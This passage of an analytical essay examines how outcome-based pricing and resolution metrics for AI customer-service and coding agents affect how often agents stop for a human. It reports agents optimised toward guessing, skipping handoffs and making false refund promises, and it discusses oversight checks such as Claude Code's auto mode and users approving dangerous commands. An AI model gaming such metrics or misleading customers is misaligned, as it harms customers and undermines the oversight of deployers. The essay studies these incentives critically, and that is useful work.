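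Selling resolutions in advance weakens the vendor's incentive but doesn't remove it. A customer on Zendesk's lower price commits to at least 100 resolutions, and Fin's plan for other helpdesks includes 50 for $49 a month. Until the customer has used these up, another resolution brings the vendor no new money, but it does bring the customer closer to paying for extra ones or buying a larger block.

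Salesforce and HubSpot, which sell software for managing customer relationships, are moving the same way. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, finds that they and Zendesk all charge by result but define it differently. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes a complicated shift from subscriptions towards charging for use and for whether the software helps. Because definitions differ, a buyer can learn little from a price per result without reading what counts as one. The details that matter are the same as in Fin's terms, such as how long the silence must last, whether a worker's reply cancels the charge, and which handoffs are billable.

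### Paying per result or per conversation

Intercom argues that charging by result makes its revenue depend directly on how well Fin performs. Customers pay nothing if the agent solves nothing, and Intercom has to improve the agent to earn more. Sierra, another seller of customer service agents, also favors charging by result. Its head, Bret Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI, expects corporate technology teams to focus more on outcome-based pricing by mid-2027, as Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*.

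Economic theory gives this view some support. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats the sale of AI work as a problem of *moral hazard*, in which the buyer can't see how much effort the seller puts in and the seller saves money by putting in less. The standard remedy is to pay according to the result. The paper describes an experiment on a hidden choice vendors often make, whether to run a cheap model or an expensive one. The buyer wanted the strongest of three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but saw only the output. The best contract started with the output's length, which was free to check. It paid 3 cents for a long output without further checks, and 47 cents for a short one if a costly comparison with a stronger model's output came out well. The buyer did 14% better than with the next best contract, which was based only on length.

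The models are old, but the logic doesn't depend on them. The experiment is limited here because the seller could only choose how good an output to produce. It couldn't decline the job and say a person should do it. A support agent can do that, but under a fee per result, doing so counts as a failure.

Decagon, a competitor of Intercom and Sierra, charges either a fixed fee for every conversation, including those that end in an escalation, or a higher fee for each full resolution. It recommends the fee per conversation, and Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, says that most of its customers choose it. Jiang gives the example of an upset user who leaves and whose case is counted as a resolution. She argues that a fee per conversation gives Decagon no incentive to push partial resolutions or avoid difficult cases, and prevents arguments about what a resolution is.

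The retailer's 100 headphone questions show what each side gets right. The costs in the first row leave out the vendor's fee, and the 60 cents in the last row is an illustrative price:

| | Answer all 100 | Hand over all 100 | Check the catalogue, hand over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the retailer and its customers | $800 | $600 | $220 |
| Vendor's revenue at $1 per resolution, billing 60% of wrong answers | $92 | $0 | $70 |
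| Vendor's revenue at $1 per resolution, billing no wrong answers | $80 | $0 | $69 |
| Vendor's revenue at 60 cents per conversation | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Jiang is right that the fee per conversation removes the reward for carrying on without a human, but it also removes the reward for performing well. Decagon would earn as much from an agent that handed every shopper to a human as from an excellent one, and the first would cost less to run. A fee per resolution at least prevents this, because Decagon is paid only when the agent resolves the shopper's problem.

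Both fees give the vendor little reason to add a catalogue check, the most useful improvement in the table. The check cuts the lowest possible cost from $600 to $220, so it is worth $380 to the retailer and its customers, mostly because it shows which 30 shoppers to hand over. A vendor paid per resolution would prefer to answer those 30 as well. After the check, its agent could tell them "no" and be right 19 times instead of 11, which would raise the vendor's revenue by about $3, from $92 to $95. A vendor paid per conversation would earn nothing extra. If the check costs more than 3 cents per conversation, neither fee gives the vendor a reason to build it.

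The popularity of Decagon's preferred fee is weak evidence that it aligns interests. The first reason Jiang lists is predictable bills, which customers might want regardless of what they think about incentives. Decagon also benefits from collecting its fee even when its agent fails, just as Intercom benefits from terms that count silence as success.

A vendor that charges per conversation can still have a reason to reduce handoffs. Decagon's first measure of its agents is the share of conversations they resolve without escalating to a human. If customers judge the product by that number when they renew, Decagon benefits from fewer handoffs however it charges.

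A buyer's choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong answer does. If errors do little harm and the main worry is an agent that doesn't try to resolve problems, a fee per resolution is probably better. If one bad answer can cost thousands of dollars, a fee of a dollar or two per resolution rewards the vendor for an agent that answers when it should stop for a human. A fee per conversation at least doesn't create that incentive.

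### Seats, prompts and tokens

Most business software vendors have traditionally charged per *seat*, a fixed amount for each person who uses the software. An extra answer from the agent then earns the vendor nothing and adds to its computing bill. A helpdesk company that charges this way also loses money if its agent does so well that the customer needs fewer workers. Seat fees therefore give vendors a slight incentive to have agents hand work to humans. Tutova reports that Zendesk's chief executive wants to eventually drop seat fees entirely, and that a new Zendesk plan, still in early access, charges for each solved problem whether an AI or a human solved it.

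Any flat fee also gives the vendor a reason to limit the agent's effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a period when Claude Code got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator attributed this to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think the provider was saving money at its users' expense, but the changes also made the agent faster, so money may not have been the motive.

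Vendors of coding agents have charged for the user's messages or for the computing itself. Until 1 June 2026, GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, charged by the prompt. Its paid plans included a monthly allowance of *premium requests*, 300 on the $10 plan, with extra ones at 4 cents each. GitHub counted each prompt the user sent, but not what the agent did on its own in response. Answering the agent's question counted as a new prompt. So did each comment a user made to redirect the cloud version of the agent while it worked, which meant users were charged for supervising it.

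Some of them found ways around this. The developer who wrote *Ask Questions* (2026) often had a model restate a request and wait for confirmation, which doubled the number of requests used. Each confirmation used three requests with a model like Claude Opus 4.5, which counted triple. The developer built a small tool that lets the agent ask its question in a separate window and wait, so that the whole exchange counts as one request. Glama, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, lists a similar tool for users of Cursor, a coding product whose monthly limit also counted each clarification. These users wanted their agents to stop more often than the price encouraged. The two homemade tools are direct evidence that a fee can change how an agent asks questions, but they don't show how many users wanted more stops.

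GitHub (2026) gave a different reason for dropping the old system. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been covering much of the difference. Copilot now charges for *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each plan includes credits equal to its monthly price, and users or their employers can buy more. Some people on annual plans keep the old system until their plan ends.

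Users therefore still pay to reply to an agent's question, but the amount now varies. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* explains that it depends on the model and the number of tokens, including earlier text that the model reuses. A one-word reply adds very little new text, but in a long session the model also has to process what came before it.

The change reversed who gains from a question. Suppose a coding agent has a 70% chance of having understood a request. The job uses $3 of tokens at list price, and a question with its reply uses 10 cents. If the agent guesses wrong, the user sends a correction and the agent does the job again. On average:

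| | Ask first | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, at list price | $3.10 | $3.90 |
| User pays at 4 cents per prompt | 8 cents | 5.2 cents |
| User pays for tokens | $3.10 | $3.90 |

With prompt billing, the question costs the user about 3 cents more and saves the vendor 80 cents' worth of tokens. With token billing, it saves the user 80 cents and reduces the vendor's sales by the same amount. A vendor that charges for tokens can therefore earn money when its agent fails to stop, because the user pays for the mistaken work and then for the repair. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen make the related point that charging for tokens can reward an agent for being wordy.

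How much the vendor gains depends on its profit per token and on whether the user has gone past the included credits, since before that point unused credits save the vendor money. Users can protect themselves better than under a fee per resolution, because they can see the waste. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, shows the credits used by each Copilot response. Although Microsoft sells the credits, its guide to saving them recommends an early stop to agree on a plan before the agent writes any code, because starting with the wrong approach can waste credits.

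### The move towards pay on completion

Charging by result is becoming more common. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that some major customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's AI completed a task, such as handling a support request. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said that the company is testing prices based on business results, according to a Chinese investment note, 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026). The reports leave out how OpenAI defines a completed task and whether it earns anything when its agent hands a task to a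 human.

Those details matter more at OpenAI than at most vendors, because it also trains the models. Intercom's changes to Fin's settings and instructions affect only Fin's customers. If OpenAI trained a model to complete more tasks without help, every business building on that model, including those that pay by the token, could get an agent that stops less often. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and its published rules for its models call for human oversight.

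No study appears to show that changing how a vendor charges changed how often deployed agents hand over to people. The argument that it should is strong because it follows from the terms of the contracts, but it predicts only the direction of the pressure. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen offer theory and an experiment on the choice of model, while Intercom and Decagon argue for their own fees.

Vendors' published figures can't settle the matter either. Intercom reported in March 2026 that Fin's average resolution rate had risen every month, to 67%, and attributed this to a better agent. A lower threshold or a change in the kinds of questions customers asked would also have raised the rate.

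Decagon is probably in the best position to measure whether the fee affects how often agents escalate to a human, because it sells the same agents per conversation and per resolution. It could compare escalation rates for similar questions under the two fees. Customers choose their own plans, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and data from customers who switched plans would be the most informative. A buyer deciding between the two could reasonably ask for these numbers.

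## Checking what counts as a completed task

Fin's reported resolution rate of 67% counts both customers who said an answer helped and customers who didn't reply after getting one. To judge whether an agent stops for a human often enough, a buyer has to separate the two groups and find out what happened to the customers who didn't reply.

### Containment, deflection and resolution

The *containment rate* is the share of conversations that never reach a human, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. The term comes from automated phone menus. Call centres counted a call as contained if the caller hung up in the menu before reaching staff. They could get this number directly from the phone system, but it included callers who gave up as well as those who got what they needed, such as their account balance.

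*Deflection* describes the same idea from the staff's side, since a deflected request never becomes work for them. Gulrajani defines the deflection rate in *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* as the share of tickets a bot handles before a human steps in, and calls it the standard measure of the past decade. The contract defines what counts as a resolution, as Fin's and Zendesk's terms show, though the word ought to mean a solved problem.

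Companies don't agree on what each word covers. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* (2026), a guest post by the analytics company CallMiner, treats a conversation that the customer abandons as a failure of containment. Gulrajani finds that vendors have counted every conversation the bot didn't escalate. The analyst Craig Durr, quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, says that only the customer, who has already left, knows whether the problem went away.

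Containment remains popular because its value is easy to express in money. In an interview for *Why AI Trained to Say "No" Is Failing Your Customers* (Willing, 2026), Steve Blood of Five9, a contact centre software company, gives the usual calculation. If a bot contains 100,000 inquiries a week and each would have cost €5, the company saves €26 million a year. It saves that much only if none of those customers comes back.

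### The same month, reported six ways

Take another retailer, with a weaker agent than the one that answers the headphone questions. In one month it has 1,000 conversations, and 300 of them reach a worker. The retailer then contacts the other 700 customers and asks what happened next. (No real survey would reach them all.)

| How the conversation ended | Solved | Gave up | Came back by phone or email | Total |
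|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer said the answer helped | 230 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| Silence after an answer | 220 | 105 | 85 | 410 |
| Customer left before any answer | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 450 | 130 | 120 | 700 |

The retailer or its vendor could describe this month with any of these figures:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, leaving out 100 conversations that a rule sent straight to staff | 700 of 900 | 78% |
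| Containment | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Resolution, counting silence after an answer | 660 of 1,000 | 66% |
| Solved, according to the customers | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Solved, and staff agree that the answer was correct | 430 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Confirmed by the customer in the chat | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |

All six are true. The gap between 45% and 43% comes from 20 customers who wrongly think their problem is solved, such as a shopper who sent back opened earphones that the warehouse will refuse but hasn't yet. The 25% is too low as an estimate of solved problems, because 220 of the customers who went quiet had what they needed and saw no reason to reply. A buyer would be as wrong to count none of the silent cases as solved as a vendor would be to count them all.

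If each handoff costs $6, containment appears to have saved $4,200. Of that, $2,700 came from solved problems and $780 from people giving up. The retailer will still spend the other $720 when 120 customers phone or write in. If the vendor charges $1 per resolution and counts silence as a resolution, it bills $660, or $1.47 for each solved problem.

Stopping for a worker wouldn't have solved all 250 of the unsolved conversations. A customer who wants a refund that the policy rules out may give up no matter who answers. To find out how many conversations a worker would have solved, the retailer needs to compare them with similar ones that workers handled.

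### Accounts of customers who got stuck

CallMiner's post opens with a customer trying to cancel a subscription that had six months left, though the company's system showed it ending the next month. The chatbot acknowledged that this looked wrong but kept explaining the cancellation policy until the customer demanded a transfer. The post attributes this to a containment target, but that is a guess. The bot may have had no rule for a billing record that contradicted itself.

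Gulrajani reports that many deflected tickets return by email or chat a few days later, so one customer generates two tickets. Blood describes a web team that boasts of 80% containment while the contact centre takes the angry follow-up calls, with nothing in the records to connect the two.

These accounts describe a believable failure but don't show how common it is. Five9 paid for the article that quotes Blood, and CallMiner sells tools for measuring what containment leaves out. The Fin customer who did count checked only 16 "resolved" tickets.

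### How the measure gets into the agent

A resolution rate starts to affect how often an agent stops for a human when the vendor uses it to choose between versions of the product, rather than just displaying it on a dashboard. Intercom has published enough about its methods to show how this happens and what the company does to limit the damage.

*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes the router that decides when Fin hands a conversation to a human. At each turn, the router uses the conversation so far and the deployer's escalation rules to choose between escalating at once, offering to escalate and letting Fin answer. Intercom first used a large language model for this, which was slow and gave the team little control over thresholds. It then trained a much smaller text classifier. The first version reached 98% accuracy but couldn't use the deployers'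 rules, which by then applied to 75% of conversations. The final version was trained on 4 million examples to make the decision, give a reason and cite the matching rule. It decided correctly 97.4% of the time on the evaluation set. In production, it handles about 90% of cases, and a large model handles the long or complicated ones.

An accuracy of 97.4% leaves 26 errors in 1,000 conversations but doesn't show what kind they are. They could be mostly missed handoffs, mostly needless ones, or confusions between escalating and offering to escalate. If 50 of the 1,000 conversations needed a handoff, a router that never escalated would still be 95% accurate. Accuracy also depends on who labelled the examples. A large model, which Yarullin calls the "teacher", labelled those for Intercom's early attempts. If a model also labelled the evaluation set, the score partly measures agreement with that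 model about which customers need a person.

Intercom then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning conversations to the old router or the new one. With the new router, the resolution rate rose significantly and the cost per resolution fell by about 3%. Yarullin adds that better thresholds cut false negatives, which presumably means missed escalations.

The resolution rate alone couldn't have shown that the new router was better for customers. The rate goes up if the router fails to detect that a customer needs a human and the customer leaves without complaining. But *confirmed* resolutions, where the customer says the answer helped, also rose significantly. That is much better evidence, because customers who gave up would rarely say the answer helped. The test still couldn't detect customers who phoned the next day, or wrong answers that customers believed.

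Two other Intercom experiments show how far each measure can drift from solved problems. Tabacof (2025), in *Slower Feels Smarter*, delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in 10% of conversations and changed nothing else. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from customers who left without saying anything, but confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points. Tabacof's best guess is that a slower reply looks like more work. Intercom made Fin faster anyway, and it now corrects for speed when it compares versions. (The new router was half a second faster than the old one, so delay can't explain its gain.)

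The second experiment, which Tabacof describes on the podcast The Experimentation Edge, is more worrying. Intercom gave Fin more of the conversation history when it wrote an answer. Positive feedback rose a lot, but so did false promises, such as telling a customer that the company would process a refund. Intercom found them because it uses language models to check Fin's answers for made-up claims, and it held the change back. After it rewrote the instructions to prevent the promises, roughly half of the gain in positive feedback remained. Some of the approval had apparently come from customers who liked what they heard and didn't yet know it was untrue.

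Tabacof says nobody can measure real resolution exactly, and that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. Intercom therefore tracks positive feedback, satisfaction scores and made-up claims alongside the resolution rate. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, says on the podcast Chain of Thought that the company doesn't want to build "a deflection machine", so a new model should raise silent resolutions without lowering confirmed ones.

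These checks are better at protecting customers from bad answers than at preserving useful stops. Tabacof mentions that the number of questions Fin asks has a huge effect on some measures. If a version loses a test because it asks more questions, the team might change its prompt so that it asks fewer and test it again, to separate the effect of the questions from everything else. But a conversation doesn't count as resolved if the customer ignores a clarifying question, so a team that keeps the versions with the highest resolution rates will tend to keep the ones that ask less, without anyone deciding that Fin should guess more.

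### Training on resolutions

Intercom also uses resolutions in training. Reid describes a *resolution model*, which predicts whether a customer would think an answer had solved the problem. Its predictions form part of the reward in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model tries different responses and is rewarded for the better ones. The reward also depends on factors such as length and the use of bullet points.

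In March 2026, Intercom replaced the outside model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, called Apex. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Apex with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes, which included teaching it to tell a solved problem from a customer who is still frustrated. Apex's resolution rate was 73.1%, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, one large gaming company's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, but the announcement doesn't split that gain into confirmed and silent cases. Fin's model page does report confirmed resolutions for the next version, Apex 2.0, crediting it with 8.6% more of them than the first version and 16.5% fewer made-up claims.

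None of these accounts gives the reward for a handoff, which largely determines what the model learns about stopping. Suppose a response earns 1 point if the case counts as resolved and a handoff earns r points. By the same reasoning as for the vendor's fee, answering earns p + s(1 − p) on average, and the model should learn to hand over when this average is less than r. At the headphone retailer, s is 60% and the right threshold is 85%, so r would have to be 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.94, almost as much as a resolution earns. If a handoff earned 0.6 or less, the model would learn never to stop. If the resolution model caught every wrong answer, r would have to be only 0.85.

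A vendor can train an agent on resolutions and still make it cautious, but only by deliberately giving handoffs a high reward. Intercom may do this, since its model page lists honest escalation and asking "instead of guessing" among Apex 2.0's features. A buyer could reasonably ask any vendor how much reward its model received in training for a correct handoff.

Intercom announced its first custom models as a way for Fin to learn "from every successful resolution", but a correct handoff doesn't count as a resolution. Doyle (2025) explains in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Intercom trains only on conversations involving Fin, not on those between customers and human staff. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that the models learn little from what a worker does after a handoff, which is the best evidence of whether the handoff was necessary.

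### Tests that reward a guess

The companies that train general-purpose models have the same problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

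Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which has a model fix real software bugs and scores it by whether the repaired code passes a set of tests. An agent that stops to ask what an ambiguous bug report means gets the same score as one that breaks the program.

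The paper's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is therefore 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% case, but the formula gives 3.) The headphone retailer's threshold of 85% gives a penalty of 5.67 points.

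The retailer's 1,000 January questions show how much the scoring matters:

| | Answer everything | Stop below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, on average | 849.5 | 534.5 |
| Wrong answers, on average | 150.5 | 15.5 |
| Handoffs | 0 | 450 |
| Score without a penalty | 85% | 53% |
| Points with a penalty of 5.67 | −3 | 447 |

Without the penalty, the agent that never stops for a human scores far higher. With it, that agent scores slightly below one that hands over every question and scores 0. Each point is worth one $6 handoff, so the 450-point gap equals the $2,700 that answering everything costs the retailer and its customers.

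Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty for a mistake on the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm differs between uses. A deployer with its own estimates of C and H, however, can set its own penalty and use it to score competing agents on its past cases.

A shorter version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the original paper's four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it, so they were criticising a practice of their own industry. OpenAI concludes that made-up answers aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

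Training can go wrong in the same way as testing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model only for being correct, which can make its confidence less accurate and increase made-up answers on other kinds of question. The paper has the model state its confidence with each answer and adds a *Brier score* to the reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while the same answer given with 35% confidence loses only 0.12. The trained models became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. They still had to answer every question, but a deployer could set its own threshold and hand over to a human when the stated confidence fell below it.

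Better scoring doesn't guarantee that models will get better at stopping when they should. The models in *Honesty over Accuracy* were told the penalty and still almost never abstained, so models probably need to be trained with penalties. *UtilityBench* and *AgentAbstain* give credit for stopping in the right place, but developers may still mostly reward answers. That would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5 at declining, though so could other changes in training.

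### Auditing a vendor's count

A deployer can check a resolution rate with its own records and some phone calls. It should start from the full list of conversations, since the vendor's list of resolved cases leaves out people who left before getting an answer. It can then group the conversations by how they ended, with each group forming a row of the survey table.

The silent cases need the most attention. Suppose the weaker retailer picks 200 of its 410 at random and contacts those customers two weeks later, long enough for a wrong promise about a return to come to light. It asks what happened with the problem and whether they had to get in touch again. Of the 120 who reply, 66 (55%) say the problem was solved, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The 80 who don't reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 33%,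 if none of them got help, to 73%, if all of them did. Trying to reach them through another channel is therefore more useful than drawing a larger sample.

Customers can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, so staff should also compare a sample of answers with the company's policies, without knowing how the vendor classified each case. The sample should include confirmed resolutions and extra cases of the kinds where a mistake is expensive. If one conversation in 200 contains a serious error, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none.

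The deployer can also match the agent's conversations with later calls, emails and chats, using order numbers, phone numbers or email addresses. CallMiner suggests looking for the same problem within 24 or 48 hours. That window would miss the tickets that Gulrajani says come back after a few days, and a customer whose parcel is rejected may take even longer to contact the company again. Some customers get in touch again even after a worker has helped them, so it is useful to compare the agent's rate of repeat contacts with the rate for similar cases that workers handled.

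Even that comparison can mislead if workers get the harder cases. A deployer with enough volume can avoid the problem by taking a random share of the cases the agent would have answered and sending them straight to staff instead. With 500 cases in each group, it could reliably tell a return rate of 15% from one of 8%. At $6 a case, the experiment would cost $3,000 and would directly show how many customers a human would have helped but the agent did not.

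A company can test whether customers are able to reach a human by having a few employees pose as customers. They should ask for a person directly, ask indirectly, get angry, write in another language, and try outside office hours or without an order number. At least one should present a record that contradicts itself, like the subscription in CallMiner's story. For each attempt, they should note how many messages it took and whether a person responded, because an agent can announce a transfer when no one is there to take it.

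All of these checks look for cases where the agent should have stopped for a human but didn't. An agent could pass them by handing over nearly everything, so workers should also check a sample of the handoffs they receive and record whether the agent already had what it needed to answer.

Vendors increasingly offer to do some of the checking. Zendesk is introducing a tool that uses AI to score every conversation, whereas most contact centres review only a small share. Gulrajani welcomes this but notes that Zendesk would still define a resolution, verify it and bill for it, and advises buyers to ask whether they can audit the verification samples. A simple test is to call back 100 customers whose cases the AI approved. Buyers could also ask a vendor like Intercom to show them conversations where an old and a new router disagreed, which Yarullin's team already studies.

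An audit applies only to the agent as it was that month. By the time Intercom announced its new model, Apex, it had already moved nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails to it, and Doyle confirms that customers can't choose which models Fin uses. A deployer can keep a fixed set of a few hundred past questions, including some that should end in a handoff, and run them every month. If the agent starts answering questions it used to hand over, the deployer has reason to call customers again.

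## Estimating what departing users cost the vendor

A retailer can cancel its contract if it audits the answers and finds too many wrong. The vendor's rule doesn't count that possible loss, which is why answering never earned the vendor less than a handoff. People also abandon products that interrupt them too much, so a vendor that fears losing users may make its agent stop either more or less often.

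### Adding lost business to the vendor's rule

Let K be the future income that a vendor loses, on average, for each wrong answer. Answering then earns

F × (p + s(1 − p)) − K × (1 − p),

and a handoff still earns nothing. The two are equal when K = F × (p/(1 − p) + s). At the retailer's threshold of 85%, p/(1 − p) is 5.67. With a fee of $1 and 60% of wrong answers billed, K must be about $6.27 for the vendor to want that threshold too.

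If K is 60 cents or less, the vendor still wants its agent never to stop. If K is $2, the vendor's threshold is 58%, so the agent hands over disputed charges but answers the headphone questions. It hands over the headphone questions only once K passes $4.60. If K is well above $6.27, the vendor becomes more cautious than the retailer would like.

Applying $6.27 to the retailer's 1,000 January questions shows whether it is a lot. An agent that answers all of them gets about 150 wrong. At $6.27 each, those errors would cost the vendor about $940 in future income, roughly what it bills for the month. Suppose the vendor expects $900 a month from this retailer for two more years, or $21,600. To cost $940, the month's errors would have to raise the chance of losing the account by 4.4 percentage points. If every month were like that, the vendor would lose about two in five such accounts within a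 year. A vendor that thinks its accounts are safer than this will want a lower threshold.

Stops can also lose the vendor business. Let J be the future income lost per stop. Every 10 cents of J raises the K the vendor needs by 67 cents.

J matters most for products sold by subscription, where an extra answer earns no fee. The vendor then compares only the two losses, J and K, and its best policy is to stop when p < 1 − J/K. The right threshold is 1 − C/H, so the two match if users punish mistakes and interruptions in proportion to their real costs. With the retailer's figures, a wrong answer would have to drive away 6.7 times as much business as a stop for the thresholds to match. If both drove away the same amount, the vendor would do best never to stop.

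### When a wrong answer costs the vendor a customer

K can be large only if someone notices the error, blames the agent, is able to switch, and is the one who pays the vendor. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, only one wrong answer in 16 meets all four. That answer would have to cost the vendor about $100 to bring the average up to $6.27.

Products differ a lot on these conditions:

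| | Notices the error | Blames the agent | Can switch | Pays the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a coding agent | Often, when the code fails | Usually | Easily | Often |
| Shopper in a retailer's support chat | Sometimes weeks later | May blame the shop | To another shop | No |
| Customer of the only local broadband company | Often, on the next bill | May blame the company | Hardly | No |
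| Driver using driver assistance | At once, in a crash | Sometimes | By cancelling or changing cars | Yes |

In both support cases, the vendor learns of the customer's anger only through the business that bought the agent. The retailer might lose the shopper without learning why. Even the coding agent's errors can stay hidden, since a security flaw may go unnoticed in working code for years.

### How people react when a system stops

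The most direct evidence that people dislike refusals comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a prompt to two language models and choose the response they prefer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses to sort the responses in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary responses won 36% of the time, refusals for lack of ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. An agent will therefore probably annoy people less if it does the safe part of a job before it stops.

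Most of these contests compare a refusal with an answer that may well be right. An unsure agent often has to choose between stopping and being wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested that choice with 599 people, who each rated 18 responses to general knowledge questions. One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. The others saw two or four refusals in place of answers, with or without a short explanation.

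People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. On a five-point scale, correct answers scored about 0.75 points above false ones, and answers of both kinds together scored about 1.9 points above refusals. Compared with a correct answer, a refusal therefore lowered satisfaction roughly three times as much as a mistake did. A subscription vendor would choose the retailer's threshold only if mistakes cost it 6.7 times as much as stops.

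An explanation such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times. People judged the answers it did give to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for agents. Participants lost nothing if an answer was false, whereas a shopper may have to pay the postage on a rejected parcel. A refusal also left participants without an answer, while a handoff usually leads to one. But the result does apply to the moment when a user clicks a rating button, and many vendors collect those ratings.

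Votes and ratings don't show whether users leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behaviour instead. Language models write with some randomness, so a model given nearly the same prompt sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case, which separates the effect of the refusal from that of the prompt. He applied this method to 15 models in two public collections of real conversations and got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of them, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

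Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjusting for prompts, only about 3 points of that gap came from the refusal itself. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, so a vendor that compares refused users with everyone else can badly overestimate J.

Kireyev's figures come from prompts that a moderation filter rated as at least slightly risky, on sites popular with enthusiasts and testers. They cover only what happens within a conversation, not whether users later cancel their accounts. Another message is also not always a good sign. In one collection, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the request or pushed harder.

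### Coding agents and the approval habit

Users who like a product but not its stops can switch the stops off. Claude Code's approval requests, for example, used to be on by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

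The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so evidently some stops don't bother them. A developer reviewing a plan has a real choice to make, while most permission requests concern routine commands.

Anthropic then tested how much protection the requests gave. It had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, *auto mode*, blocked 89% of the same commands.

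Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a second model reviews proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

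Fewer, better-placed stops can therefore serve a vendor's commercial interest and also be safer than frequent permission requests, which users often approve without reading. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion, since it sells the product and longer runs without a human mean more use of it. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic called this arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

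Users were already giving Claude Code more freedom before the change. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, in the longest sessions the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that users' trust grew steadily, though some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste.

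### Tesla's reminders to watch the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road. A cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes. The car news site Electrek reported in late 2025 that a driver who looks at a phone for too long gets a warning. FSD can then switch itself off and record a strike, and five strikes lead to a suspension.

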